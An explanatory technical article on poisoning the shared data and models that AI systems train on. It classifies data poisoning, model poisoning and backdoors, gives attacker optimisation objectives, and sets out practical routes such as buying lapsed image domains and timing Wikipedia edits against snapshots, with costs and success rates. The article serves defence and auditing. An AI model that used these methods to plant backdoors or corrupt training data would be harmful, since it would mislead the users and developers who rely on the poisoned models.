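# Poisoning of shared knowledge bases that AI systems learn from: corrupted data, corrupted models and backdoors

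## What a shared knowledge base is and what poisoning it means

Most AI systems learn from material that their makers did not produce. A language model trains on web pages written by millions of strangers, and a company that needs an image classifier often starts from a model that someone else trained and put online. A shared knowledge base is a store of data or trained models that many parties contribute to and that AI systems learn from. Knowledge base poisoning means deliberately adding harmful material to such a store so that systems learning from it malfunction. The material may be text containing false statements, photographs with wrong labels, or a model whose internal numbers someone has altered. The attacker doesn't need to break into the victim's computers, because the victim fetches the material and trains on it.

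### How a system learns from a base

In the simplest case, a training example pairs an input $x$, such as a photograph, with the desired output $y$, such as the label "stop sign". The model is a function $f_\theta$ from inputs to outputs, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters, the numbers that can be adjusted. In a neural network, the parameters are arranged in layers. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Semantic Communication for Vision*, write the basic layer as $h = \sigma(Wx + b)$. The layer multiplies its input by a table of weights $W$, adds the numbers $b$, and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function $\sigma$. The $W$ and $b$ of all the layers make up $\theta$, which contains many billions of numbers in large models.

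A loss $\ell$ measures how far the model's output lies from the desired one. Training lowers the average loss over all $N$ examples,

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

and it does so in small steps. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ gives, for each parameter, the slope of the loss, and a gradient step moves every parameter a little way downhill: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. (In practice each step uses a small batch of examples.) The formula has no term for where an example came from or whether it is true.

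A model with one parameter that gives the same number for every input will, if trained to minimize squared error, learn the average of the labels. If 99 labels are 10 and somebody has changed the hundredth to 110, the model outputs 11 instead of 10. The poisoning rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned, is 1%, and every output is 10% too high. A network with millions of parameters can instead fit a small, unusual group of examples and, on everything else, behave almost as it would have without them, which is why poisoning can be hard to notice.

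Most of a language model's training requires no human labels because the model learns to predict the next piece of text. This first stage, which uses a very large general corpus, is called pretraining. Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant or an agent through further training, for instance on model answers and ratings. Developers increasingly look for improvements in this later stage, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on the international scientific assessment of that name. Both stages can use shared material, so poisoned material can enter at either.

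### Where the phrase comes from

Researchers on semantic communication use the phrase "knowledge base poisoning". An ordinary network copies bits without interpreting them. In semantic communication, which its developers hope to build into sixth-generation mobile networks, the sender and receiver share learned models, and the sender transmits extracted meaning instead of every bit. Meng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications*, define the attack as the "premeditated introduction of harmful data into the knowledge base by an adversary", particularly where the base is open to the public. They divide it into data poisoning, model poisoning and backdoor attacks.

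"Data" in that definition includes AI models, because the knowledge base of Meng and colleagues consists of both models and data samples. *A Survey on Semantic Communication Networks* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower sense. It lists knowledge base poisoning separately from data poisoning and model poisoning, and uses the term for attacks in which an intruder reaches the servers where the knowledge is stored and plants false entries. The broader sense is more useful to a defender, because bad training data and tampered parameters can produce the same symptoms, and the operator seldom knows at first which of them is the cause.

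The survey by Meng and colleagues also describes how such a knowledge base is built and updated. A cloud server trains a large model on data from many places and sends it to edge servers, which are mid-sized computers close to the users. The edge servers exchange the model, or slices of it, and retrain it together through federated learning. In this method, each participant trains on its own local data and sends only its model changes to a server, which merges them into one global model and sends that back. The merged model then goes to end devices such as sensors, which are too weak to retrain it. A request for an update starts another round of exchange and retraining at the edge. The survey places poisoning in the training phase, which comes before any messages are sent, so the harm is already present when communication begins, and the affected end devices cannot remove it by retraining.

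### One image from sender to receiver

*Scene Graph-Aided Probabilistic Semantic Communication for Image Transmission* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose shared knowledge base is a set of counts taken from Visual Genome, a large collection of annotated photographs. The design also lets users build counts from their own data and upload them to a server, which merges them and sends the result to everyone.

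Suppose the sender has a photograph of a man in a hat. A neural network on the sender's side, trained on the same annotated photographs, finds the objects and writes the scene as triplets such as (man, wearing, hat). The sender then checks how predictable the relationship is:

$$p(r \mid h, t) = \frac{\text{Count}(h, r, t)}{\sum_j \text{Count}(h, r_j, t)},$$

where $h$ and $t$ are the two objects and $r$ is the relationship between them. If the base holds 100 pairs of a man and a hat, 80 of them marked "wearing" and 20 "holding", then "wearing" has probability 0.8. The system leaves out relationships that pass a threshold, for example 0.5, so the sender transmits only (man, hat). If "hat" is also the likeliest companion of "man", the sender can leave that out too. The receiver has the same counts, fills each gap with the likeliest candidate, and feeds the restored triplets to an image generator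 that draws the picture.

If a malicious contributor adds 120 false records of men holding hats, the base has 80 "wearing" records and 140 "holding" records, and the probability of "wearing" falls to 0.36. This part of the system still works as long as the sender and receiver have the same poisoned counts. "Wearing" is no longer predictable, so the sender transmits it, and the message uses more bandwidth but arrives correct. But if the sender has the old counts and the receiver has the new ones, the sender omits "wearing" and the receiver fills in "holding" instead.

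Poison in the trained network does more damage. If false annotations have trained the sender's network to output "holding" when a man is wearing his hat, the sender transmits the wrong triplet and the receiver restores it perfectly. The receiver's generator is also a learned model, and a poisoned one can turn a correct triplet into a wrong picture.

Many designs have no counts that anyone could inspect. In *Storage-Scalable Progressive Semantic Communication via Knowledge-Base Reuse* (2026), an encoder $\phi$ turns the image $I$ into features, a quantizer $\nu$ rounds them, and a decoder $\phi^{-1}$ rebuilds the image. Over a perfect channel the receiver gets $\hat{I} = \phi^{-1}(\nu(\phi(I)))$, so the picture's quality depends on the learned functions in that expression. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Polymorphic Backdoor against Semantic Communication via Intensity-Based Poisoning*,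 explain that engineers train the encoder and decoder together, and that the shared knowledge base is what the two learn. One poisoned training set therefore affects both, and neither has an independent reference for checking the other. The receiver can then turn certain inputs into an image the attacker chose, while still rebuilding ordinary images correctly.

*Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a small change to the shared knowledge base can silently bias both the encoder and the decoder, because the encoder uses it to decide what to send and the decoder uses it to restore what is missing. This holds for jointly trained systems, but the hat example suggests that it is a little too strong for systems with explicit, synchronised counts, where part of the damage cancels out. In both kinds of system, the network's own alarms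 don't go off, because packet delivery and bit error rates remain normal.

### The other shared bases

Semantic communication is a young field, and most people who need to worry about poisoning run other kinds of systems. In the knowledge bases below, a single system also learns from many contributors.

| Shared base | What a system learns from it | Who contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Web corpora | A language model learns to predict text, and picks up facts, opinions and programming along the way | Anyone who can publish a page or post a comment |
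| Wikipedia | A language model learns encyclopedic facts and the wording that goes with them | Volunteer editors, many of them anonymous |
| Public knowledge graphs | A model learns a vector for each entity and relation, and uses the vectors to infer missing facts | Volunteers, institutions, and programs that extract facts from text |
| Jointly trained models | All participants end up with one set of parameters, merged from their updates | Each phone, hospital or edge server that takes part |
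| Repositories of published models | A user takes over finished parameters and either runs them or trains them further | Companies, universities and individuals with an account |

A knowledge graph stores facts as triplets, such as (Paris, capital of, France). Cheng and colleagues describe TransE, a common algorithm for learning from these graphs, which treats a relation as a movement from one entity's vector to another's. Training moves the sum of the vectors for "Paris" and "capital of" towards the vector for "France". A false triplet enters the same loss as a true one and changes the same vectors, so it can also disturb the model's answers about other facts that share an entity or a relation with it.

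The categories overlap. *Knowledge Abstraction for Knowledge-based Semantic Communication* (2025) counts formal definitions of concepts, knowledge graphs and trained neural networks as forms of shared knowledge. The networks that Guo and colleagues describe keep a stock of ready-made encoders and decoders, effectively a model repository, so that newcomers don't have to train their own.

The most important distinction, which people often blur, is whether a system trains on a knowledge base or only looks things up in it when answering. A chatbot that searches Wikipedia for each question and copies a false date from an article has not learned the date. Once an editor corrects the article, the chatbot's next search returns the right one. A language model trained on the false article may store the date in its parameters, and correcting Wikipedia does not change the model until someone retrains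 it. For systems that learn, knowledge base poisoning refers to the training case, though the same base can serve both uses and the same false edit can cause both kinds of harm.

Some systems fall in between. In the system of Zhu and colleagues, the counts come from contributed data, but the two ends look them up as a reference, and recounting without the false records repairs them. In *Mentor-Telemachus Bond* (2025), pretrained models turn large datasets into vectors, which are stored in a database as the shared base. This base then guides the training of each participant's encoder, so deleting a bad vector would not undo its effect on the encoders.

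### What poisoning damages, and how to measure it

In their survey, Meng and colleagues write that poisoning targets integrity and availability. Integrity means that data stays consistent, accurate and safe from unauthorised change as it moves through the system. A classifier that works normally except that it misreads one kind of road sign has lost integrity. Availability, in their usage, is the system's ability to do its job with reliable outputs, and their standard example of lost availability is a classifier made useless by poisoned data. A narrower definition of availability is common elsewhere. In a presentation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev defines an availability breakdown as disruption of timely and reliable access to the model, and an integrity violation as incorrect model output. A server that responds promptly with nonsense has therefore lost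 availability in the survey's sense, but under the narrower definition it is mainly an integrity failure. Anyone comparing incident reports has to check which meaning each writer intended.

Accuracy is the share of test cases that a system gets right. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a word, pattern or circumstance. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs, which contain no trigger. If a sign classifier correctly identifies the signs in 940 of 1,000 ordinary photographs, its clean accuracy is 94%.

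Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the system does what the attacker wanted. If an auditor adds a suspected trigger to 200 photographs of stop signs and the classifier labels 190 of them as speed limits, the attack success rate is 95%. This rate needs a baseline, because an unpoisoned classifier might make the same mistake on, say, 4 of the 200, and only the excess over that 2% is evidence of an attack. It must also be kept separate from accuracy on ordinary inputs. If the classifier correctly labels 940 of 1,000 ordinary photographs and the other 10 photographs with the trigger, its combined accuracy is 950 in 1,200, or 79%. That figure suggests a mediocre classifier and hides the fact that it does well on ordinary photographs and fails on almost all those with the trigger.

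Authenticity is whether the output is true to the facts, or to the message that was sent. A language model that fluently and confidently gives the wrong opening year for a bridge has failed on authenticity, but the error doesn't affect its accuracy on a test that never mentions the bridge. In semantic communication, authenticity fails if the sender photographs a stop sign and the receiver gets a picture of a speed limit sign, even if the picture is sharp and noise-free. An output can also be true to the message but not to the facts, as when a system faithfully transmits a false statement.

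### Poison and ordinary error

Shared knowledge bases contain many errors that nobody planted. Meng and colleagues note that noise, missing values and inconsistencies in data can cause misunderstandings and even failed communication, and they recommend data cleaning against both these flaws and poisoning. Honest parties can also misunderstand each other when their knowledge bases differ. *Knowledge-Base based Semantic Image Transmission Using CLIP* (2025) points out that the receiver may then misinterpret a message even when the channel is perfect.

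Poisoning differs from error in its intent, which isn't visible in the data, although a pattern may be. Random mistakes point in different directions and partly cancel. In the toy model above, one label that is 100 too high and another that is 100 too low leave the average at 10. An attacker's changes tend to push in the same direction, but honest mistakes can too, for instance when a team of annotators misunderstands an instruction and mislabels every photograph of one kind. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about bases that drift apart over time, where the effects of an attack and of natural change can look alike. The difference hardly matters for the trained model, since the same wrong examples produce the same gradient regardless of who supplied them or why. It matters to the people who run the base, because an annotator who made a mistake will usually accept the correction, while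 an attacker may try again with changes that are harder to detect.

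## How to tell data poisoning, model poisoning and backdoors apart

Meng and colleagues divide knowledge base poisoning into data poisoning, model poisoning and backdoor attacks, as if every case belonged to exactly one of the three. Many cases belong to two. "Data" and "model" name the place where the attacker writes, while "backdoor" names what the attacker leaves behind. Whoever classifies a case therefore has to answer two questions:

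- Where did the attacker write? It may be the training data, or it may be the parameters, including the updates that participants send to a jointly trained model.
- What did the attacker plant? It may be general damage, a targeted error on a few chosen inputs, or behaviour tied to a trigger.

An example of model poisoning from Meng and colleagues shows why both questions are needed. A classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it has a special sticker on it, but handles other images correctly. The sticker is a trigger, so this is a backdoor. The example comes from BadNets, a 2017 work by Gu and colleagues. According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, they added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, so the attacker altered the data. But a victim who downloads the finished classifier receives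 poisoned parameters, and the sticker causes the same mistake.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor through data alone, with no access to the victim's model. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) planted one in a face recognition system by adding around 50 samples to a training set of about 600,000.

Knowing which channel an attacker used doesn't tell an investigator what to look for in the output. Meng and colleagues also tend to pair each channel with one kind of harm, writing that data poisoning generally aims to degrade accuracy, and that model poisoning leaves accuracy intact but makes the model misclassify chosen inputs. But in their own example of data poisoning, an attacker subtly alters training samples so that a semantic communication system gets specific instances wrong. NIST lists model poisoning that only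 lowers a joint model's accuracy.

### A procedure for classifying a case

Before asking either question, it helps to check whether the model is poisoned at all. A sticker can also fool a classifier that nobody has tampered with, because attackers can compute small changes to an input that cause a model to make a mistake. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. If a model trained without the suspect base makes the same mistake on the same input, poisoning is probably not the cause. A system that looks things up should also be asked again with the lookup switched off. If the error disappears, it was in the looked-up text and not in the parameters.

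Retraining from trusted starting parameters on the suspect data can show how the attack got in. If the behaviour returns, it came from the data. If it doesn't, the source may be the downloaded starting model or other participants' updates. This test takes a lot of compute for a large model, and a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one because a small retraining run may fail to learn what the full run learned. The source may also be the training code. NIST treats control of the source code as a separate capability, and an attacker who manipulates the randomness used in training or the structure of the network can do harm even when the data and starting parameters are clean.

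The first check is accuracy on ordinary inputs, because poisoning that degrades a whole model usually shows up in the standard performance figures, according to NIST. If those figures look normal and the complaint concerns a particular input, the next test is to remove the suspicious word or object from that input and add it to unrelated inputs. If the error disappears from the original input and appears in the others, the case is a backdoor. If the original input still produces the error and the others do not, it is a targeted error. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) studied targeted errors in which the model misclassifies one chosen image that nobody has modified.

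According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the input at the time of use. With language models, however, the attacker may not need to control the input, because an innocent user may type the trigger. In its chapter on generative AI, NIST classifies an attack that makes a model produce degenerate output whenever a query contains a particular trigger word as targeted poisoning, although it is a backdoor by NIST's own test.

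### The three as optimisation problems

The difference between the channels is easiest to see in what the attacker gets to choose. Let $D$ be the honest training examples and $P$ the poisoned ones, of which the attacker can insert at most $k$. Let $A(\theta)$ be a score for how well a model with parameters $\theta$ serves the attacker. Data poisoning is then the problem

$$\max_{|P|\le k} A\big(\theta^*(P)\big), \qquad \theta^*(P) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D\cup P} \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big).$$

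In the right-hand part, the victim trains as usual on all the examples, clean and poisoned, and finds the parameters $\theta^*(P)$ with the lowest total loss $\ell$. The attacker chooses $P$ in anticipation of this training. The problem is called bilevel because one optimisation sits inside another. For general damage, $A$ is the model's average loss on ordinary test inputs. For a targeted error, $A(\theta) = -\ell(f_\theta(x_0), y_0)$, where $x_0$ is the chosen input and $y_0$ is the wrong output the attacker wants for it.

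The one-parameter model from the previous section learns the average of its labels. If it has 99 honest labels of 10, an attacker who wants it to output 12 can add one label of 210. If the operator rejects labels above 110, one poisoned label can raise the output only to 11 and two only to 11.98, so the attacker needs three. The attacker can influence the parameter only through training on the examples.

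In model poisoning the attacker skips that step. For a published model the problem is

$$\max_{\theta'\in S} A(\theta'),$$

where $\theta'$ stands for the parameters that the attacker writes into the file and $S$ for the set of models that would pass the recipient's checks. In the toy case the attacker types in 12. (If the victim trains the model further, an inner training problem comes back, and the attacker has to choose parameters whose effect survives it.) For a jointly trained model, the attacker controls one update $u$ among $n$:

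$$\max_{u\in U} A\big(\theta - \eta\, F(g_1,\dots,g_{n-1},u)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the current joint model, $g_1,\dots,g_{n-1}$ are the honest participants' updates, $\eta$ is the step size, $F$ is the server's rule for combining updates (in the simplest case, an average), and $U$ is the set of updates the server accepts. This describes a single round, but an attacker who takes part in many rounds can plan across them.

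A backdoor needs a different objective, because the attacker wants two things at once. Let $w$ be whatever the attacker writes, and $\theta(w)$ the parameters that the victim ends up with as a result. The attacker solves

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{(x,y)\in V}\Big[\ell\big(f_{\theta(w)}(x),\,y\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(f_{\theta(w)}(T(x)),\,y^{t}\big)\Big],$$

where $V$ is a set of ordinary inputs with their correct outputs, $T(x)$ is the input $x$ with the trigger added, $y^t$ is the output that the attacker wants to force, and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about forcing it. The left term keeps clean accuracy high. The right term drives up the attack success rate, and Chen and colleagues give a rate above 90% as an example of what an attacker would aim for.

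This formula applies whether $w$ is a set of poisoned examples $P$, a model file $\theta'$ or an update $u$. If $w$ is $P$, training produces $\theta(w)$. A backdoor is defined by the attacker's objective, so an attacker can plant one through any channel that is open.

### What official documents mean by the terms

The definitions in the NIST taxonomy fit the two questions fairly well. In data poisoning an adversary "controls part of the training data", while model poisoning "operates through model control", meaning control of the parameters. NIST defines targeted and backdoor poisoning by their effect, and says that model poisoning can produce either. Its definition of model poisoning covers malicious updates in federated learning, tampered models from a supplier, and malicious code that a supplier adds to a model. Such code can do damage as soon as somebody loads the file, whatever the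 model has learned, so an investigator should treat it separately from poisoned parameters.

The EU's AI Act uses these terms more narrowly. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15* page, which gives the text for high-risk AI systems, calls for measures against "data poisoning", meaning tampering with the training data set, and "model poisoning", meaning tampering with "pre-trained components used in training". It also mentions adversarial examples but not backdoors, so a backdoor counts as data poisoning if it was inserted through the training data set and as model poisoning if it was inserted through a pre-trained component.

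This differs from federated learning research, where model poisoning normally means sending a harmful update. An update is not a pre-trained component, and on a literal reading it is not part of the training data set either. It can still fall under the law, because the same paragraph opens with a general duty to resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and the named attacks are only examples of what the measures shall include "where appropriate". It is less clear how "unauthorised third parties" applies to a hospital or a phone that the operator has admitted to the joint training. Since "model poisoning" can refer to different incidents in a compliance report and a federated learning paper, a case file should record the channel in plain words beside the label.

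### Whether model poisoning is always stronger

Meng and colleagues write that model poisoning is more effective than data poisoning. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of learning on small distributed computers, gives the usual reason. A participant in joint training who can send any update can send the one that training on poisoned data would produce, so model poisoning can achieve anything that data poisoning can. For a long time, data poisoning didn't seem able to achieve everything that model poisoning can, because most updates an attacker could invent don't correspond to any obvious dataset.

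Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that under certain conditions the reverse holds as well. ("Byzantine" is the computer scientists' term for participants who may behave in any way at all.) In their setting each user $n$ has a dataset $D_n$ and a personal model $\theta_n$, and all users share a global model $\rho$. Training minimises

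$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \sum_n \mathcal{R}(\rho, \theta_n).$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}_n$ measures how badly a user's model fits that user's data, and $\mathcal{R}$ is a penalty that pulls the personal models and the global model together. In a gradient attack, the attacker sends the server any plausible update of its choice in each round. By the theorem, a gradient attack whose updates converge can drive $\rho$ to a chosen target model if and only if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, some dataset brings $\rho$ within $\varepsilon$ of that target.

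The proof uses an intermediate attack in which the attacker keeps the same personal model in every round. Because the updates converge, the attacker can find a fixed model that produces nearly the same update as the limit. The attacker then invents inputs, labels them with this model, and submits them as data. With enough of this data, honest training on the attacker's device recovers the fixed model, which then steers the global model as the attacker intended.

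Each step depends on an assumption. The losses must be convex, which means roughly that training can't get stuck at a solution worse than the best one, and the step size must stay constant. The system must also have a property that Farhadkhani and colleagues call local PAC* learning, which means that a user who supplies enough data consistent with a preferred model will, with high probability, get a model close to it, whatever the other users submit. They prove this for linear and logistic regression. Deep networks generally lack this property because swapping neurons gives different parameters that compute the same function, so there is no unique preferred model to recover. The theory still applies to the last layer of a deep network if the earlier layers are fixed, but then the attacker must be able to make inputs that produce any desired internal representation.

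An attack may need little poisoned data. In a test on handwritten digits, ten honest users held 60,000 images between them, and an attacker with 2,000 data points made the global model read each digit as the next one up. Those points included images with pixel values outside the normal range, which a simple check would catch. The attack also worked with values kept in range, but it needed many more points. For linear regression, a single data point is enough in theory, but its magnitude grows with the number of users, so it would stand out in a large system.

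Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, experimented on whole deep networks by searching for images whose gradients came as close as possible to a malicious update. Poisoning as little as 1% of the data points reduced an image classifier to random guessing. Overall, though, the poisoned images did less harm than the malicious updates. One reason is that a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels gives the attacker only 3,072 numbers to adjust, far fewer than the network has parameters. The attacker also saw the model's current weights and made new poison at every training step. Someone who edits a web page months before a company trains on it can do neither, so the 1% figure is weak evidence about attacks on web-scale data.

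A later result restores part of the gap between data poisoning and model poisoning. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) studied how well a jointly trained model generalizes to new data when $f$ of its $n$ participants are malicious. They measured stability, which is how much the loss on any input can change when one honest training example changes. For convex losses and a server that averages only the most mutually consistent updates, poisoned data worsens stability by an amount proportional to $f/(n-f)$. If at least a third of the participants are malicious and can send anything, stability worsens by an amount at least proportional to $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$. With 100 participants, going from 40 attackers to 49 raises the first expression from 0.67 to 0.96 and the second from 1.4 to about 5. Boudou and colleagues have no comparably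 strong lower bound for cases where less than a third of the participants are malicious.

The two theorems are compatible because the equivalence covers attacks that stabilize, while the worst case of Boudou and colleagues relies on attackers who watch the honest participants' updates and suddenly change what they send. A participant with poisoned data cannot react this way because its dataset is fixed before training starts.

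Model poisoning is at least as strong as data poisoning, and sometimes stronger, because the attacker can choose updates freely. But data poisoning is not necessarily the lesser threat. In simple convex systems it can reach the same target, and it is harder to expose because an accused participant can hand over the whole dataset and prove that every computation was correct. If an operator collects data instead of updates and computes the gradients centrally, an attacker can no longer react during training but can still steer the model.

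### Five cases

If a contributor to a public image collection swaps labels at random, the attack is data poisoning, and it causes general damage if enough labels are wrong. If the contributor relabels only a handful of pictures that resemble one particular sign, the attack is still data poisoning, but the harm is a targeted error. A hospital in a joint training scheme might also flip labels in its own records, then train on them and report the result honestly. This is data poisoning too, even though the server receives only an odd update, because the hospital followed the training procedure and corrupted only its data.

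Suppose an encyclopedia editor changes the opening year of a bridge to a false one, and a language model trains on the page. This is data poisoning with a targeted error, and it damages authenticity. The bridge's name is not a backdoor trigger just because the falsehood appears only when somebody mentions the bridge. The variation test checks for a trigger by adding the name to an unrelated question, such as one about cookery. The name should not change the recipe. If it did, the model would have a backdoor.

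When the server of a jointly trained model receives an oversized update, an attacker has most likely changed the parameters directly, although a faulty device could also be the cause. The attacker may want to wreck the model, or may have enlarged the update so that a backdoor in it survives averaging with everyone else's updates. The update's size alone doesn't show which purpose it serves, so the server has to test the merged model with and without it. Either attack is model poisoning under NIST's definition, but the AI Act's narrower wording doesn't clearly cover it.

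If someone alters a published classifier and uploads it again under a familiar name, the channel is the model's parameters. This counts as model poisoning under every definition above, at least if the victim uses the classifier as a starting point for training. Testing is needed to find out what the altered model contains. NIST cites research in which backdoors in pre-trained models persisted after further training, so good results after fine-tuning don't rule out a backdoor. An honest publisher may also have trained a model on poisoned data without knowing. In that case the original channel was data and nobody tampered with the file, but the person who downloads it faces the same harm and has no dataset to inspect.

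In the last example, an attacker publishes web pages that pair an unusual phrase with some unwanted behaviour, and a developer's crawler collects them. The attacker is using data to plant a backdoor. Calling this just "data poisoning", as the AI Act's wording would, is correct but could lead an auditor to check only general accuracy.

The two answers vary independently, so the table gives each possible answer its own row. A case combines one of the first two rows with one of the last three.

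| Finding | Access the attacker needs | Visible signs | Who can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison written into data | A way to add or change training examples, such as an editing account or a web page | Wrong labels or false statements, though correctly labelled examples can also carry poison | Whoever holds the training data |
| Poison written into parameters | A place in the joint training, or control of a model file before the victim loads it | An update unlike the others, or a file that differs from the publisher's original | The server that merges the updates, or a downloader who can compare the file with a trusted copy |
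| General damage | Either channel, usually with a large share of the examples or participants | Lower accuracy on ordinary inputs | Anyone with a labelled test set and an earlier result to compare |
| Targeted error | Either channel, with no control over the input at the time of use | Wrong output on a few inputs and normal accuracy elsewhere | Someone who knows the right answer and checks that input |
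| Backdoor | Either channel, and a way for the trigger to reach the input | None until the trigger appears | An auditor who finds the trigger, or who finds the poisoned examples or parameters |

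## Who can write to the base, and how much of what they write is kept

To poison training data, an attacker needs a place to write, and the writing has to last until somebody trains on it. An operator can estimate how exposed a system is by going through its data sources one at a time. For each source, the operator needs to find out who can change the material, whether a change stays up until a crawler (a program that fetches web pages automatically) or a downloader copies it, and how much of the copied material gets past the developer's filters. The shares multiply:

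$$p = P(\text{written})\times P(\text{copied}\mid\text{written})\times P(\text{kept}\mid\text{copied}).$$

An attacker has to make about $k/p$ attempts to get $k$ poisoned documents into the final training set, where $p$ is the chance that any one attempt succeeds. If $p$ is 1%, getting 100 documents in takes about 10,000 attempts. Site owners decide who may post, crawler operators decide what to copy, and developers decide what to keep, so whoever runs the system usually controls only some of the steps that determine $p$ and has to measure or guess the effect of the rest.

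For years, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training set and studied what would follow. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined whether an attacker could make such changes, and found two ways to do it. Their measurements date from 2021 to 2023, and some of the conditions have changed since.

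### Lists of web addresses

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses and captions, without the images themselves, because storing the pictures would take hundreds of terabytes and could raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years after the maintainer collected the addresses, and the pictures may have changed by then even though the list hasn't. A domain registration lapses when its owner stops paying, and whoever buys the domain next controls what every listed address on it returns. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different pictures at the same address. The attacker doesn't have to guess when a download will happen, since the domain can serve poisoned images for as long as the new registration lasts.

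In 2022, researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets that list images by web address, and counted the images on domains that had lapsed and were for sale. For 60 dollars a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which contain roughly 400 and 700 million captioned images. That is about 40,000 images in the smaller dataset. For 1,000 dollars, the share was between 0.02% and 0.79%, depending on the dataset. (The revised paper also gives 2023 values, from about 0.01% to 0.61%.) Older datasets are more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, 1,000 dollars would already have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

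Carlini and colleagues tested whether such small shares matter by training an image model on a local copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images for each target, or 0.00025% of the data. An attacker who buys a domain can't edit the captions, which are in the published list, so they chose addresses whose captions already contained the word they wanted. The model mislabeled six of ten chosen pictures, and a safety filter built on the same kind of model flagged nine of ten harmless pictures as sexual content.

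The attack only affects people who download the images after the domain has changed hands. To see whether anyone was still downloading them, the team bought six lapsed domains for each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of a picture. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They also looked for signs that somebody had already done this, and found none. An auditor who has an old copy of a dataset can use their method. A changed picture alone is weak evidence, because site owners often resize and replace pictures. More than 170 million of LAION-400M's images changed within a year of its release. A changed picture is suspicious when its domain has also changed owner. In a smaller dataset, CC3M, the team compared how the pictures looked and found only one domain with this pattern. It belonged to a domain dealer who answered every image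 request with an advertisement. For LAION-400M they checked only a few thousand of the affected domains, so they could have missed a small attack.

After the team warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets added hashes, which are digital fingerprints that let a downloader reject any picture that has changed. But LAION-400M's maintainers made the check optional, and three comparable datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes. Two old face datasets already had hashes before the warning, but nearly all the programs people used to download them didn't check the hashes. Lists of addresses are still in use. In August 2024 LAION (2024) replaced its largest collection with Re-LAION-5B, which again consists of captions and links. The English part of that list was downloaded 4,269 times in one month of 2026 from LAION's page on Hugging Face, a repository of datasets and models,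 though not everyone who downloaded the list necessarily fetched the pictures. Anyone who trains on such a list should find out whether it has hashes of the image contents and whether the download program checks them.

### Snapshots of Wikipedia

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but other editors usually undo vandalism quickly. Developers, however, don't train on the live site, because Wikipedia forbids them to crawl it. They train on snapshots, which are complete copies that the Wikimedia Foundation, the organisation behind Wikipedia, publishes at regular intervals. A false edit gets into a snapshot if

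$$t_{\text{edit}} < t_{\text{copy}} < t_{\text{revert}},$$

where $t_{\text{copy}}$ is the moment when the snapshot program reaches the article. Suppose someone changes a bridge's opening year at 14:00, the program copies the article at 14:20, and an editor restores the right year at 14:30. The live article was wrong for half an hour, but that snapshot will always be wrong, and so will any training set made from it.

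Randomly timed edits would rarely work. But when Carlini and colleagues did their study, the program that copied Wikipedia started on published dates and went through the articles in a fixed order for nearly a day, so an outsider could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. They call timing an edit this way frontrunning. To estimate how often it would succeed, they analysed 18 months of edit histories without making any edits themselves. About 32% of the reversions in English Wikipedia came more than an hour after the edit. They cautiously assumed that an edit would succeed only if it was made by the earliest moment at which the program might have copied the article and survived until the latest such moment. On that basis, they estimated that frontrunning would succeed 6.5% of the time.

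The 6.5% is the average chance that a single well-timed edit gets into the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues describe it as the share of Wikipedia's articles that an attacker could poison, which is easy to misread. At 6.5%, poisoning 250 articles would take about 3,800 edits, all within a day or so, and Wikipedia would probably block the accounts long before the edits were finished. An attacker who targets only five articles has much better odds, because five edits don't attract attention and the attacker can try again at the next snapshot.

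They repeated the analysis for 35 other languages, and 22 of those Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. A smaller encyclopedia takes less time to copy, which makes the copying time of each article easier to predict. The low figures may understate the risk. In some small Wikipedias, such as the Slovak and Slovenian ones, edits are so rare that the team could not determine when the program had copied each article, and their cautious method produces a low estimate when the timing is uncertain.

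Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. The snapshots have changed since then, apparently for other reasons. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in its public task tracker, announces a new export system and ends the second snapshot of each month. It recommends the new files because they are more stable, and doesn't mention poisoning. The new exports draw on an internal table of the current text of every page, refreshed daily, according to an earlier entry, *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025).

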